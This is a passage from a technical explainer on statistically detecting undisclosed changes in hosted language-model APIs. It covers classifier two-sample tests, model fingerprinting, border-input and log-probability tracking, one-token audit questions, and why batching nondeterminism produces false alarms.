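where $P$ is the old output distribution and $Q$ the new one. The best possible classifier puts an answer in $A$ whenever the new version is more likely than the old one to give it. This makes $Q(A)-P(A)$ as large as it can be, and that maximum is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. The best possible accuracy is therefore

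$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two versions never give the same answer. If the old version refuses 10% of prompts and the new one 18%, a classifier that uses only refusals has an expected accuracy of 54%.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. Apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 55% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.10. It sets no upper limit on the distance, because a better classifier might have scored higher.

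Faults that affect only some requests limit the accuracy of any classifier. If a fraction $f$ of requests goes to a faulty server, the distance between the old distribution and the new mixture is $f$ times the distance between normal and faulty answers. The Claude routing error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, so a classifier judging single answers could have had an expected accuracy of at most 58%, even if every faulty answer had been unmistakable.

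### How many answers the test needs

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the power of a one-sided 5% test is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At a true accuracy of 55%, 400 held-out answers give a power of only about 64%. The table shows how many are needed for 80%, counting both versions together.

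| True accuracy | Total variation distance at least | Held-out answers for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | about 15,500 |
| 52% | 0.04 | about 3,900 |
| 55% | 0.10 | about 620 |
| 60% | 0.20 | about 150 |
| 70% | 0.40 | about 40 |

Training the classifier requires answers in addition to these. More training answers usually make the classifier more accurate, but an answer used for training can't also be used in the test. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) notes that a classifier with too little training data is unlikely to find a signal, and that a small held-out set has too little power to confirm one.

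Auditors with a small reference sample face another difficulty. If the held-out part contains 50 old answers and 500 new ones, a classifier that always predicts "new" is right 91% of the time without having learned anything. The remedy in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) is to compute the error rate separately for each version and average the two. With error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ on $n_0$ old and $n_1$ new answers, the standard error of the average is

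$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{e_0(1-e_0)}{n_0}+\frac{e_1(1-e_1)}{n_1}}$$

The formula with separate error rates can help even when the samples are equal in size. Suppose a classifier predicts "new" whenever it finds a refusal, and the held-out part contains 20 refusals among 200 old answers and 36 among 200 new ones. The accuracy is 54%, just short of the threshold. The simple formula gives a p-value of about 5.5%, while the formula with separate error rates gives about 1%. They differ because the simple formula treats the predictions as coin flips, but the accuracy of a classifier that nearly always predicts "old" varies much less by chance.

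Accuracy also does not reflect how confident each prediction was. Suppose 3% of the new version's answers contain a phrase that the old version never uses, and the classifier can only guess about the rest. Among 200 old and 200 new held-out answers, it identifies six with near certainty and gets about half of the other 394 right. Its expected accuracy is below 51%, which is too close to chance to be evidence of a change. But if the model had not changed, the chance that all six answers with the phrase came from the new sample would be about 1.5%. A statistic that gives more weight to confident predictions can detect this difference.

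*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds its test on the classifier's predicted probabilities. The odds that the new version wrote an answer, multiplied by a known constant, equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is under the new version than under the old one. A test based on the true likelihood ratio has the highest possible power, and a good classifier approximates that ratio.

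### What classifiers find in the text of different models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognize which of several models had written a text. They sent the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained an existing embedding model on 10,000 answers per model and held out the other 1,000 for testing. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

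Models from different companies are easy to tell apart, but results within one family are more relevant to an auditor comparing versions. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, classification accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. When distinguishing only two sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1%, for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to 85.5%. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also found that classifiers mainly confused related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, by the power formula, about 90 held-out answers would be enough to detect the difference between the hardest Qwen pair 80% of the time. Training required much more data, with 20,000 answers used for each pair.

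To find out what the classifiers relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' answers and trained new classifiers on the altered answers.

| What remained of the answers | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
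| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, still reached 85.5%, so word choice alone evidently identifies a model most of the time. The classifier's weights can be read as a list of each model's typical phrases. Most of the accuracy remained after translation into another language, so the models must also differ in what they include and how they arrange it. Summarizing removes much of this detail, which would explain the large drop in accuracy.

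Further training can create such differences or remove them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had only learned to continue text, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model distilled from the one it replaces may therefore inherit much of the old model's style, which could make the change harder to detect than a switch to an unrelated model.

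### Where the differences come from

Different training data is the most obvious but not the only explanation for these traces. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, first confirmed that a classifier could tell apart six public models of about the same size with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then trained their own models from scratch and removed one difference at a time. Each comparison involved three models, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

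Classifier accuracy was 55.6% for models of three sizes trained on the same data. It was 49.4% for three models that differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and 46.1% for three that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The order affected how often the models used particular words more than the initial weights did. The order was also detectable after fine-tuning, with an accuracy of 40.3% for copies of one model fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders.

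An accuracy of 40% is better than guessing in Suzuki and colleagues' test, because with 10,000 held-out texts, chance would rarely produce more than about 34%. They also had up to a million training texts per model, far more than most auditors could buy. The traces faded as pretraining continued, though the researchers doubt that developers could eliminate them in practice.

These results limit what an auditor can conclude from a rejection. The three models with different seeds scored similarly on reasoning tests, and Suzuki and colleagues think differences in word frequency are unlikely to cause significant practical problems. If a provider repeated a training run with the same data and settings, a large enough classifier test could probably distinguish the new model from the original, even if no customer noticed a difference.

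### Small changes and quantization

A classifier may do much worse when the weights stay the same. Sun and colleagues collected answers from one Llama model under different methods of choosing tokens. The classifier distinguished answers made by always taking the likeliest token from those made by ordinary random sampling with 59.6% accuracy. It did no better than guessing, with 50.0% accuracy, at distinguishing ordinary random sampling from sampling among only the few likeliest tokens.

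Sun and colleagues describe such accuracies as only marginally better than chance. That is fair for identifying the source of a single answer, but detecting a change is easier because it can draw on many answers. If they held out 1,000 answers for each setting, as they did in their main experiment, any accuracy above about 51.8% would be significant at the 5% level, and 59.6% would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

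The same distinction matters for quantization. Rounding the weights can alter each answer so slightly that a classifier's accuracy stays near 50%, and an auditor with a few hundred held-out answers would not notice the change. The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues and the Hamming test could still detect it, since both often detected 4-bit weights with a few hundred answers or fewer. A classifier that reads isolated answers lacks the trusted copy that the rank-based test uses, and unlike the Hamming test, it has to handle the large variation between topics. An auditor can also give the classifier the prompt, but it still has to learn from examples what the old version would normally have said.

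### Leakage between the two parts

The threshold formula assumes that the held-out answers are independent of the training answers. Suppose a service returns a stored copy of an earlier answer when it receives the same prompt twice. One copy may end up in the training set and the other in the held-out set. The classifier can then match the held-out copy to the training copy and give it the same label, so it will appear to detect a change even if the model is the same. Suzuki and colleagues removed near-duplicates, only about 0.1% of their data, before splitting their texts.

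Accuracy can also be misleading when answers to the same prompt appear in both the training and held-out parts. Suppose the old version usually dates some event to 1912 and the new one to 1913. The classifier can memorize the two years and label the held-out answers correctly. The output distribution for that prompt has changed, so rejecting the null hypothesis is right, but the accuracy will overestimate how well the classifier does on new prompts. To estimate accuracy on new prompts, the auditor should put all the answers to a prompt in the same part, with equal numbers from each version for every prompt. If some prompts went to only one version, the classifier could succeed by recognizing their topics.

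A stricter check is to test the classifier on prompts from another source. Sun and colleagues did this with four collections of prompts, including two of real user conversations. Classifiers trained on one collection and tested on the others picked the right model out of four 88% to 99% of the time, so they had not merely memorized the prompts.

### High accuracy from formatting alone

Lopez-Paz and Oquab found an early example of a classifier succeeding for an uninteresting reason. They used the test to judge image generators and got near-perfect accuracy for all of them, whether the pictures looked good or bad. The classifier could tell generated images from photographs by their faint checkerboard patterns alone. When they ran the test on features from a network trained on natural images, the results began to separate good generators from poor ones.

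Formatting can play the same role in text. Headers, bullet points and bold type alone gave 73.1% accuracy in the table above, so a new version that only uses more headings could produce a very high score. The detection would be correct, but it wouldn't show a customer whether the advice had become worse. The extra headings could also hide a more serious change, because once accuracy is near 100%, another difference can't raise it much.

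The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting from both samples and train again. If accuracy falls to 50%, the classifier was probably relying on formatting. Auditors can also have another model paraphrase all the answers, though this may erase the change they are looking for. Asking the models for plain text is less useful, because changing the prompts may itself change the models' behavior. When Sun and colleagues tried it on four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

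### When learning the features is worth the cost

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared their test with kernel tests on research articles from different fields, using between 138 and 394 held-out articles. At a 1% significance level, their test with a small neural network distinguished all five pairs of fields every time, while the standard MMD test's power ranged from 88% to 100%. On photographs of facial expressions, the two tests performed about equally well. Articles on neuroscience and deep learning differ in vocabulary far more than two versions of a model usually do, so these results are little evidence of which test would detect a small update first.

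Fixed kernels have trouble when the important differences vary from one kind of answer to another. A new version might write shorter code but longer medical advice, and a single measure of similarity may suit neither. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) therefore used a neural network to learn the kernel in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. They trained it on one part of the data to maximize the test's expected power, then ran an ordinary MMD permutation test on the other. In their experiments on artificial data, particle physics and images, the learned kernels beat both simple kernels and classifier tests.

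They also showed that the accuracy test is almost a special case of MMD. The test's kernel gives two answers a similarity of 1/4 if the classifier assigns both to one particular version, and 0 otherwise. This discards everything else the network has learned about the answers. A learned kernel keeps more of that information, so the held-out answers can still help determine how the versions differ.

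An auditor's choice of method depends first on how many answers they can get. The main Hamming experiments used 250 answers from each version. Splitting those 500 answers evenly leaves 250 for training and 250 for testing, and the classifier would then need a true accuracy of about 58% for the test to have 80% power. Sun and colleagues' classifiers kept improving until they had about 10,000 training answers per model. An auditor with only a few hundred stored answers from a version that is no longer available will usually do better with a fixed kernel, or with a simple classifier on top of existing embeddings, which has less to learn.

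With a simple classifier, the auditor can also use cross-validation instead of a fixed split. They divide the data into, say, ten parts and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, so every answer counts toward the test. The predictions are not independent, so the auditor has to get the p-value by shuffling all the labels and retraining after each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining after each shuffle even with a single split, although it expects the test to perform only slightly differently without shuffling. Retraining a thousand times takes little compute for a logistic regression but a lot for a large neural network. In continuous monitoring, the auditor can instead test each new batch of answers before adding it to the training data.

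Fixed features are also better when the auditor already knows what to look for. If the concern is refusals, a classifier can at best learn to recognize them, and it uses up part of the sample for training. A trained classifier is more useful when both versions are still available, answers are easy to collect and the change could be anywhere, especially if it consists of many slight shifts in wording that no single feature would reveal.

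## How few queries can reveal a change?

The main Hamming experiments used 250 answers from each version, and trained classifiers often need thousands. Many of those answers carry little information. If a model starts its answer to some prompt with "Paris" 99.99% of the time, a small update will probably leave that unchanged, and asking a thousand times won't help. For other prompts, the model gives two first words nearly equal probability, and a slight shift in its scores can change which one it usually produces. An auditor who finds such prompts may need only a handful of one-token answers.

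### Border inputs and temperature

Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens share the highest score for the first position of the answer. How much such a prompt helps depends on the temperature. Suppose only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap of $\Delta$. Its probability is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

An update that widens the gap by a small amount $\delta$ raises $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/T$. A single answer either is or isn't the first token, so it varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the shift by this noise and squaring gives

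$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

The number of answers an auditor needs is inversely proportional to this ratio. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ is $1/4$ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without bound as $T$ approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero.

Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition and prove it for a full vocabulary, where the ratio for an update of unit size is

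$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J^\top \Sigma J h$$

Here $h$ is the direction in which the weights move, $J$ describes how the token scores change with the weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token probabilities. The only exceptions are updates that move all the tied scores by the same amount, and almost no direction $h$ does this.

The table applies the two-token formula to an update that widens the gap by 0.01. It gives the number of new answers needed for 80% power at a 5% threshold, assuming the auditor knows the old probability exactly.

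| Temperature | Tied prompt: probability after the update | Answers needed with a tie | Answers needed with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | about 310,000 | about 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,100 | over 18 million |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | about 35 | beyond any budget |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 6 | beyond any budget |

At temperature 1, both prompts are almost useless for detecting an update this small. At temperature 0.001, it takes six answers to the right prompt to reveal the change, and the wrong prompt will never reveal it.

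Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties between scores, although in theory two scores should almost never be exactly equal. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of the computed scores and to small numerical variations between runs on the same service. A server that computed every answer identically would probably show few border inputs at temperature 0, and the auditor would have to raise the temperature slightly to find any.

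### How B3IT works

The method built on this result, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), begins with a search for border inputs. The auditor sends very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeps every prompt that produces more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the search misses a quarter of the border inputs. A fourth try would find half of these, but most fourth tries would go to prompts with no tie. They would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of the candidates were border inputs. Among 20,000 candidates per model, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs.

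Next, the auditor collects a reference sample of, say, 50 answers to each border input. To check for a change later, they send the same inputs a few more times. The simplest rule is to report a change if either sample contains a token missing from the other.

This rule is very good at detecting a broken tie. If the model now always gives one of the two tokens, the other is in the reference sample but not in the new one, and the rule reports a change. The difficulty is false alarms. With two equally likely tokens and $n$ new answers, an unchanged model shows only one of them with probability

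$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

That is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. The 50 reference answers will almost certainly contain both tokens, so they add negligible error. A better rule could not eliminate this error. Chauvin and colleagues prove that for any test of this kind, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed change add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$, or about 6% for three answers.

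Ten answers to one prompt may not be enough, because an update may happen to move the two tied scores by nearly the same amount, and real border inputs are not always evenly split. If the split is 90 to 10, three answers from an unchanged model are all the same 73% of the time. Using several prompts makes the result depend less on any one of them. In the experiments, asking five prompts ten times each worked better than asking one prompt fifty times, and the final setup used five prompts with three answers each.

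With five evenly split prompts, the simple rule would raise a false alarm 76% of the time, because at least one prompt would usually give three identical answers by chance. B3IT instead computes the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt, then compares the average of the five distances with a threshold. If the reference is an even split, three identical answers give a distance of 1/2 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. The average then exceeds a threshold of 0.4 only if at least four of the five prompts give three identical answers, which happens by chance 1.6% of the time. The test always detects an update that breaks all five ties, but more than half the time it misses one that breaks only three.

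### Sensitivity and cost on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues measured B3IT's sensitivity on TinyChange, their benchmark of models altered by graded amounts. The variants on which the Hamming test scored an AUC of 0.67 came from the benchmark's first version. In that version, the fine-tuning examples came from real conversations with GPT-4. The tested models already wrote in a similar way, so this training changed them less than unfamiliar material would have. For B3IT, they used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and widened the range of changes: 1 to 4,096 steps of fine-tuning, deletion of between a millionth and all of the weights, and much fainter noise.

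B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90. Running it every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, since 15 one-token answers an hour come to about 131,000 tokens a year. The best competing text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

The average includes noise that was probably too faint to change any answers, so a perfect score may not have been possible. But every change in the benchmark was to the weights of a fairly small model, so the results do not show how well B3IT detects an edited system prompt or a partial routing fault.

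### Live monitoring with border inputs

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, sending each border input three times a day. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This criterion filters out chance results, but a fault that lasted three days would not have counted. Eight endpoints met it. At these endpoints' prices, hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 a year each, and the initial search and reference sample would have cost less than a cent.

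One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In its documentation, the company lists the redirect as a move within the same lineage and says it does not redirect automatically when prompting patterns, style or verbosity differ materially. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the replacement "entirely different". Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar swap at other hosts. The remaining five have no known explanation, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed, so the study gives no error rates for live services.

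B3IT does not work on every endpoint. In a later search of 131 endpoints with up to 2,000 prompts each, 76% had at least one border input and 69% had the five that the method normally uses. Raising the temperature produces more candidates but makes them less sensitive. Many services also behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than just above it, so an auditor should use exactly the same temperature for the reference and the new answers. Chauvin suspects special handling at 0 but has no full explanation.

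Border inputs are also specific to a model. The odds that a prompt is a border input were 2.4 times as high if it was one at another host of the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if it was one for a different model. So after a change, the auditor may have to search for new border inputs before resuming monitoring. Leshin and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring their fixed set of prompts, which works for any endpoint.

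### Log-probability tracking

Auditors with grey-box access don't need a tie. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with each answer. In an earlier method by Chauvin and colleagues, log-probability tracking, the auditor repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token. The returned values fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the method averages them over each sample and computes

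$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lvert \bar a_i-\bar b_i\rvert$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in the returned lists, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the old and new samples. If a token is missing from one list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. A permutation test then supplies the p-value.

On the first version of TinyChange, this method had an AUC of 0.915. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the Hamming test needed about one in two to be deleted. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, with the AUC differing by about one percentage point between a one-letter prompt and a 33-token prompt. A grey-box auditor can see a small movement in the scores directly on almost any prompt, whereas a black-box auditor needs a tie to make it visible.

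The method was weaker on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning did, which probably explains the difference.

At GPT-4.1 prices, log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year for one query an hour, so collecting a sample of ten takes ten hours. B3IT costs $2.20 a year but runs a complete test every hour. In the later comparison, B3IT was nearly as accurate as the grey-box method.

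The cheaper method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Providers can also make one-token queries more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints that provided log probabilities, querying them hourly for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and two did not answer.

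### Everyday questions with one-word answers

Searching for border inputs takes some effort, and a provider could easily recognize a stream of stray letters as a test. Two methods from 2026 instead use ordinary questions at temperature 1. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for random items, such as a number, color, animal or city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and their most common answers differ from model to model. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47.

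Ten questions in four languages give 40 answer distributions per model. Bruckner compares them by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts wrong ones, was 7.3% with all 40 distributions, 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries), and 23.3% with one.

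These rates are for telling different models apart, so they are weak evidence about small updates. It is also unclear how stable the answers are when the same model runs on different systems. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, and in ten of them the distance was greater than for the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Some of those providers may have been serving altered models, so the ten pairs are not necessarily all false alarms.

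Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a similar test for companies that resell access to other firms' models. They use five questions with a fixed set of possible answers and ask each one 50 times. The reference sample, collected from a trusted source, contains 1,000 answers per question. A chi-squared test compares the answer counts for each question, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

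$$C=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\frac{\arctan C}{\pi}$$

A p-value of 0.5 adds zero to the sum, while a very small one adds a large number. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, so a single informative question is enough to reveal a change. Unlike Fisher's method, this one remains approximately valid for small p-values even when the individual tests are correlated.

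The researchers tried the test on every ordered pair of 16 recent models, with one model advertised and the other served in its place. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. With 50 requests, the rate fell to 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. A full audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, not counting the reusable reference sample. That is trivial for an occasional check, but hourly audits would cost roughly $26 to $420 a year, far more than B3IT costs.

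Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings. The test always rejected GPT-6 Sol when the model was given instructions such as to prefer the last option. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test reported no change for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at least 69% of audits but frequently rejected some other models. Whether these rejections are false alarms depends on what the auditor is looking for, as with the system prompts that Wang and colleagues added.

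### What a one-token alarm cannot tell

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services hide this text. The auditor then cannot see the first token the model generates, and the first visible token depends on a long passage that varies from run to run. The auditor also pays for the hidden tokens, which removes much of the cost advantage. Chauvin and colleagues could not test two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock for this reason. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning users cannot switch off, such as OpenAI's o-series. He also found leading chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. Miao and colleagues allow up to 1,024 tokens and read only the final answer, so auditors can still use their test on some reasoning models.

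The first token of an answer can also stay the same when later ones change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider might make its model end answers sooner at busy times to save money. That change could leave the first token unaffected.

An alarm doesn't show whether the change matters. On a border input at very low temperature, a shift of 0.01 in the scores can turn an even split into near certainty, while the same shift at temperature 1 moves a probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. The size of the jump therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary answers have changed. In one of the 37 suspected changes found with log probabilities, the tokens were written differently but had the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

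Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a first check that triggers a more thorough investigation, and B3IT could serve the same purpose. For that investigation, the auditor needs a reference sample of full answers to the prompts they care about, collected before the first check raises an alarm, because single tokens cannot show whether the model's advice or code has become worse.

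## Why can an unchanged model look changed?

A test can report a change in a service that nobody has modified. Chance alone can make two samples differ. An auditor may also treat related answers as independent, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is. The provider's servers may also compute answers slightly differently from one hour to the next, which changes the outputs even though the weights, system prompt and settings stay the same.

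Two runs of the same model sometimes produce scores that differ, by chance, more than the published scores of two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single planned test, so an auditor who tests every day or checks many possible differences at once needs a further correction.

The rate also fails to hold if the auditor uses the first sample to decide what to count in the second. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same competition mathematics problems twice, with 128 attempts at each problem each time. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first round, but it solved seven of those 25 in the second, each exactly once. Anyone counting newly solved problems would have concluded that it had learned to solve 28% of the problems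 it previously couldn't. Problems with no successes can only stay the same or improve, so any luck in the second round looks like progress. An auditor would make the same mistake by selecting prompts that the old version never refused and counting how many the new version refuses.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Ten answers to one prompt are good evidence of how a model responds to that prompt, but weak evidence of how it responds to others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Under this view, answers to the same question are not independent draws, so a standard error calculated as if they were is wrong.

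Suppose an auditor sends 25 prompts ten times each to estimate how often a model refuses prompts of that kind. Some prompts nearly always produce a refusal and others never do, so two answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, $m$ the number of answers per prompt, $n$ the total number of answers and $s^2$ the variance of a single answer's score. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors then simplifies to

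$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is $1+9\times 0.3=3.7$. The 250 answers therefore carry about as much information as $250/3.7\approx 68$ independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.9 times the naive one.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. For MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 percentage points without clustering and 1.62 with clustering. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

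Repeating each prompt more often hardly helps. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, unlimited answers to 25 prompts provide only as much information as about 83 independent answers, compared with 250 from asking 250 different prompts once each.

The naive test is more likely to report a false change when the two versions receive different prompts. If the auditor drew 25 new prompts for the second sample, the test would report a change in an unchanged model about 31% of the time instead of 5%. With the same prompts in both samples, the differences between prompts largely cancel out. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error from these differences.

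Permutation tests that shuffle the labels within each prompt avoid the problem in another way. Their false-alarm rate is correct for the prompts tested, however much those prompts differ, provided the answers to each prompt are independent. The result applies only to those prompts. Suppose refusals to one of the 25 prompts rise from none in ten answers to ten in ten, while the counts for the other 24 stay the same. Only 2 of the 184,756 ways to divide that prompt's 20 answers into two groups of ten put all the refusals in one group, so the test can easily detect the change. It would do so even if no other prompt, tested or untested, were affected.

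To draw a conclusion about prompts in general, the auditor has to treat each prompt as one observation. In this example, the refusal rate rose by an average of 4 percentage points, and the standard error computed from the 25 per-prompt differences is also 4 points. This is far too little evidence to conclude that the new version refuses more often overall.

### How server load changes the arithmetic

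Server load can make answers vary even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab report sending one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different completions. They trace the variation to how servers group requests.

A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch to use its hardware efficiently, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The routines that multiply matrices and sum long lists of numbers use different methods for different batch sizes. With a small batch, for example, a routine may split one long sum among several processor cores and then combine the partial sums.

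In exact arithmetic this would make no difference, but computers round after every step. *Notes & Learnings* (2025), a commentary on He's article, gives an example with 16-bit numbers, which near 1,250 can represent only whole numbers. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 and then adding 23.4 again gives 1,276, while adding the two 23.4s first and then 1,230 gives 1,277.

Horace He argues that the randomness usually comes from changes in batch size, which depends on other customers' traffic. Engineers already knew about this rounding, but many blamed parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this is rarely the cause, because the routines used to run language models normally add in a fixed order for a given batch size. When his team used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes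 that this was much slower, which helps explain why providers don't do it by default.

Rounding changes the token scores very slightly, and the same token usually still scores highest. But if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, rounding may change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. Longer answers contain more near-ties, so they are more likely to diverge.

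Xu and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-8B answer 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong, compared with four when the requests were sent one at a time. Batching was therefore the main cause, but an auditor can't remove it entirely by sending requests slowly, because the server may still batch them with other customers' requests. Sampling each problem many times worked much better. On a set of 1,163 problems, 18.9% appeared to change when the researchers used one answer per problem, compared with 0.8% when they used the success rate over 128 answers.

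The effect persists at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on four kinds of processor and recorded token probabilities while varying the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Border inputs, the near-tied prompts that B3IT uses, fall in the sensitive range, so they respond to changes in server load as well as to tiny model updates.

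Other parts of the serving software have similar effects. When Verma (2026) changed only the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, the output text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts (*Inference for Reasoning Models*). Servers also save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this caching makes answers diverge even when the server handles one request at a time. An auditor who sends the same prompt ten times in a row may therefore get one answer computed from scratch and nine that relied on the cache.

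Some services let the user fix a seed, the number that determines the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that this makes the draws repeatable but usually can't remove variation in the probabilities themselves when someone else runs the service.

### One model name, many configurations

Providers may also spread requests for one model over different kinds of hardware. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The outputs had changed, so the alarm was correct, but a customer worried about new weights would have considered it false.

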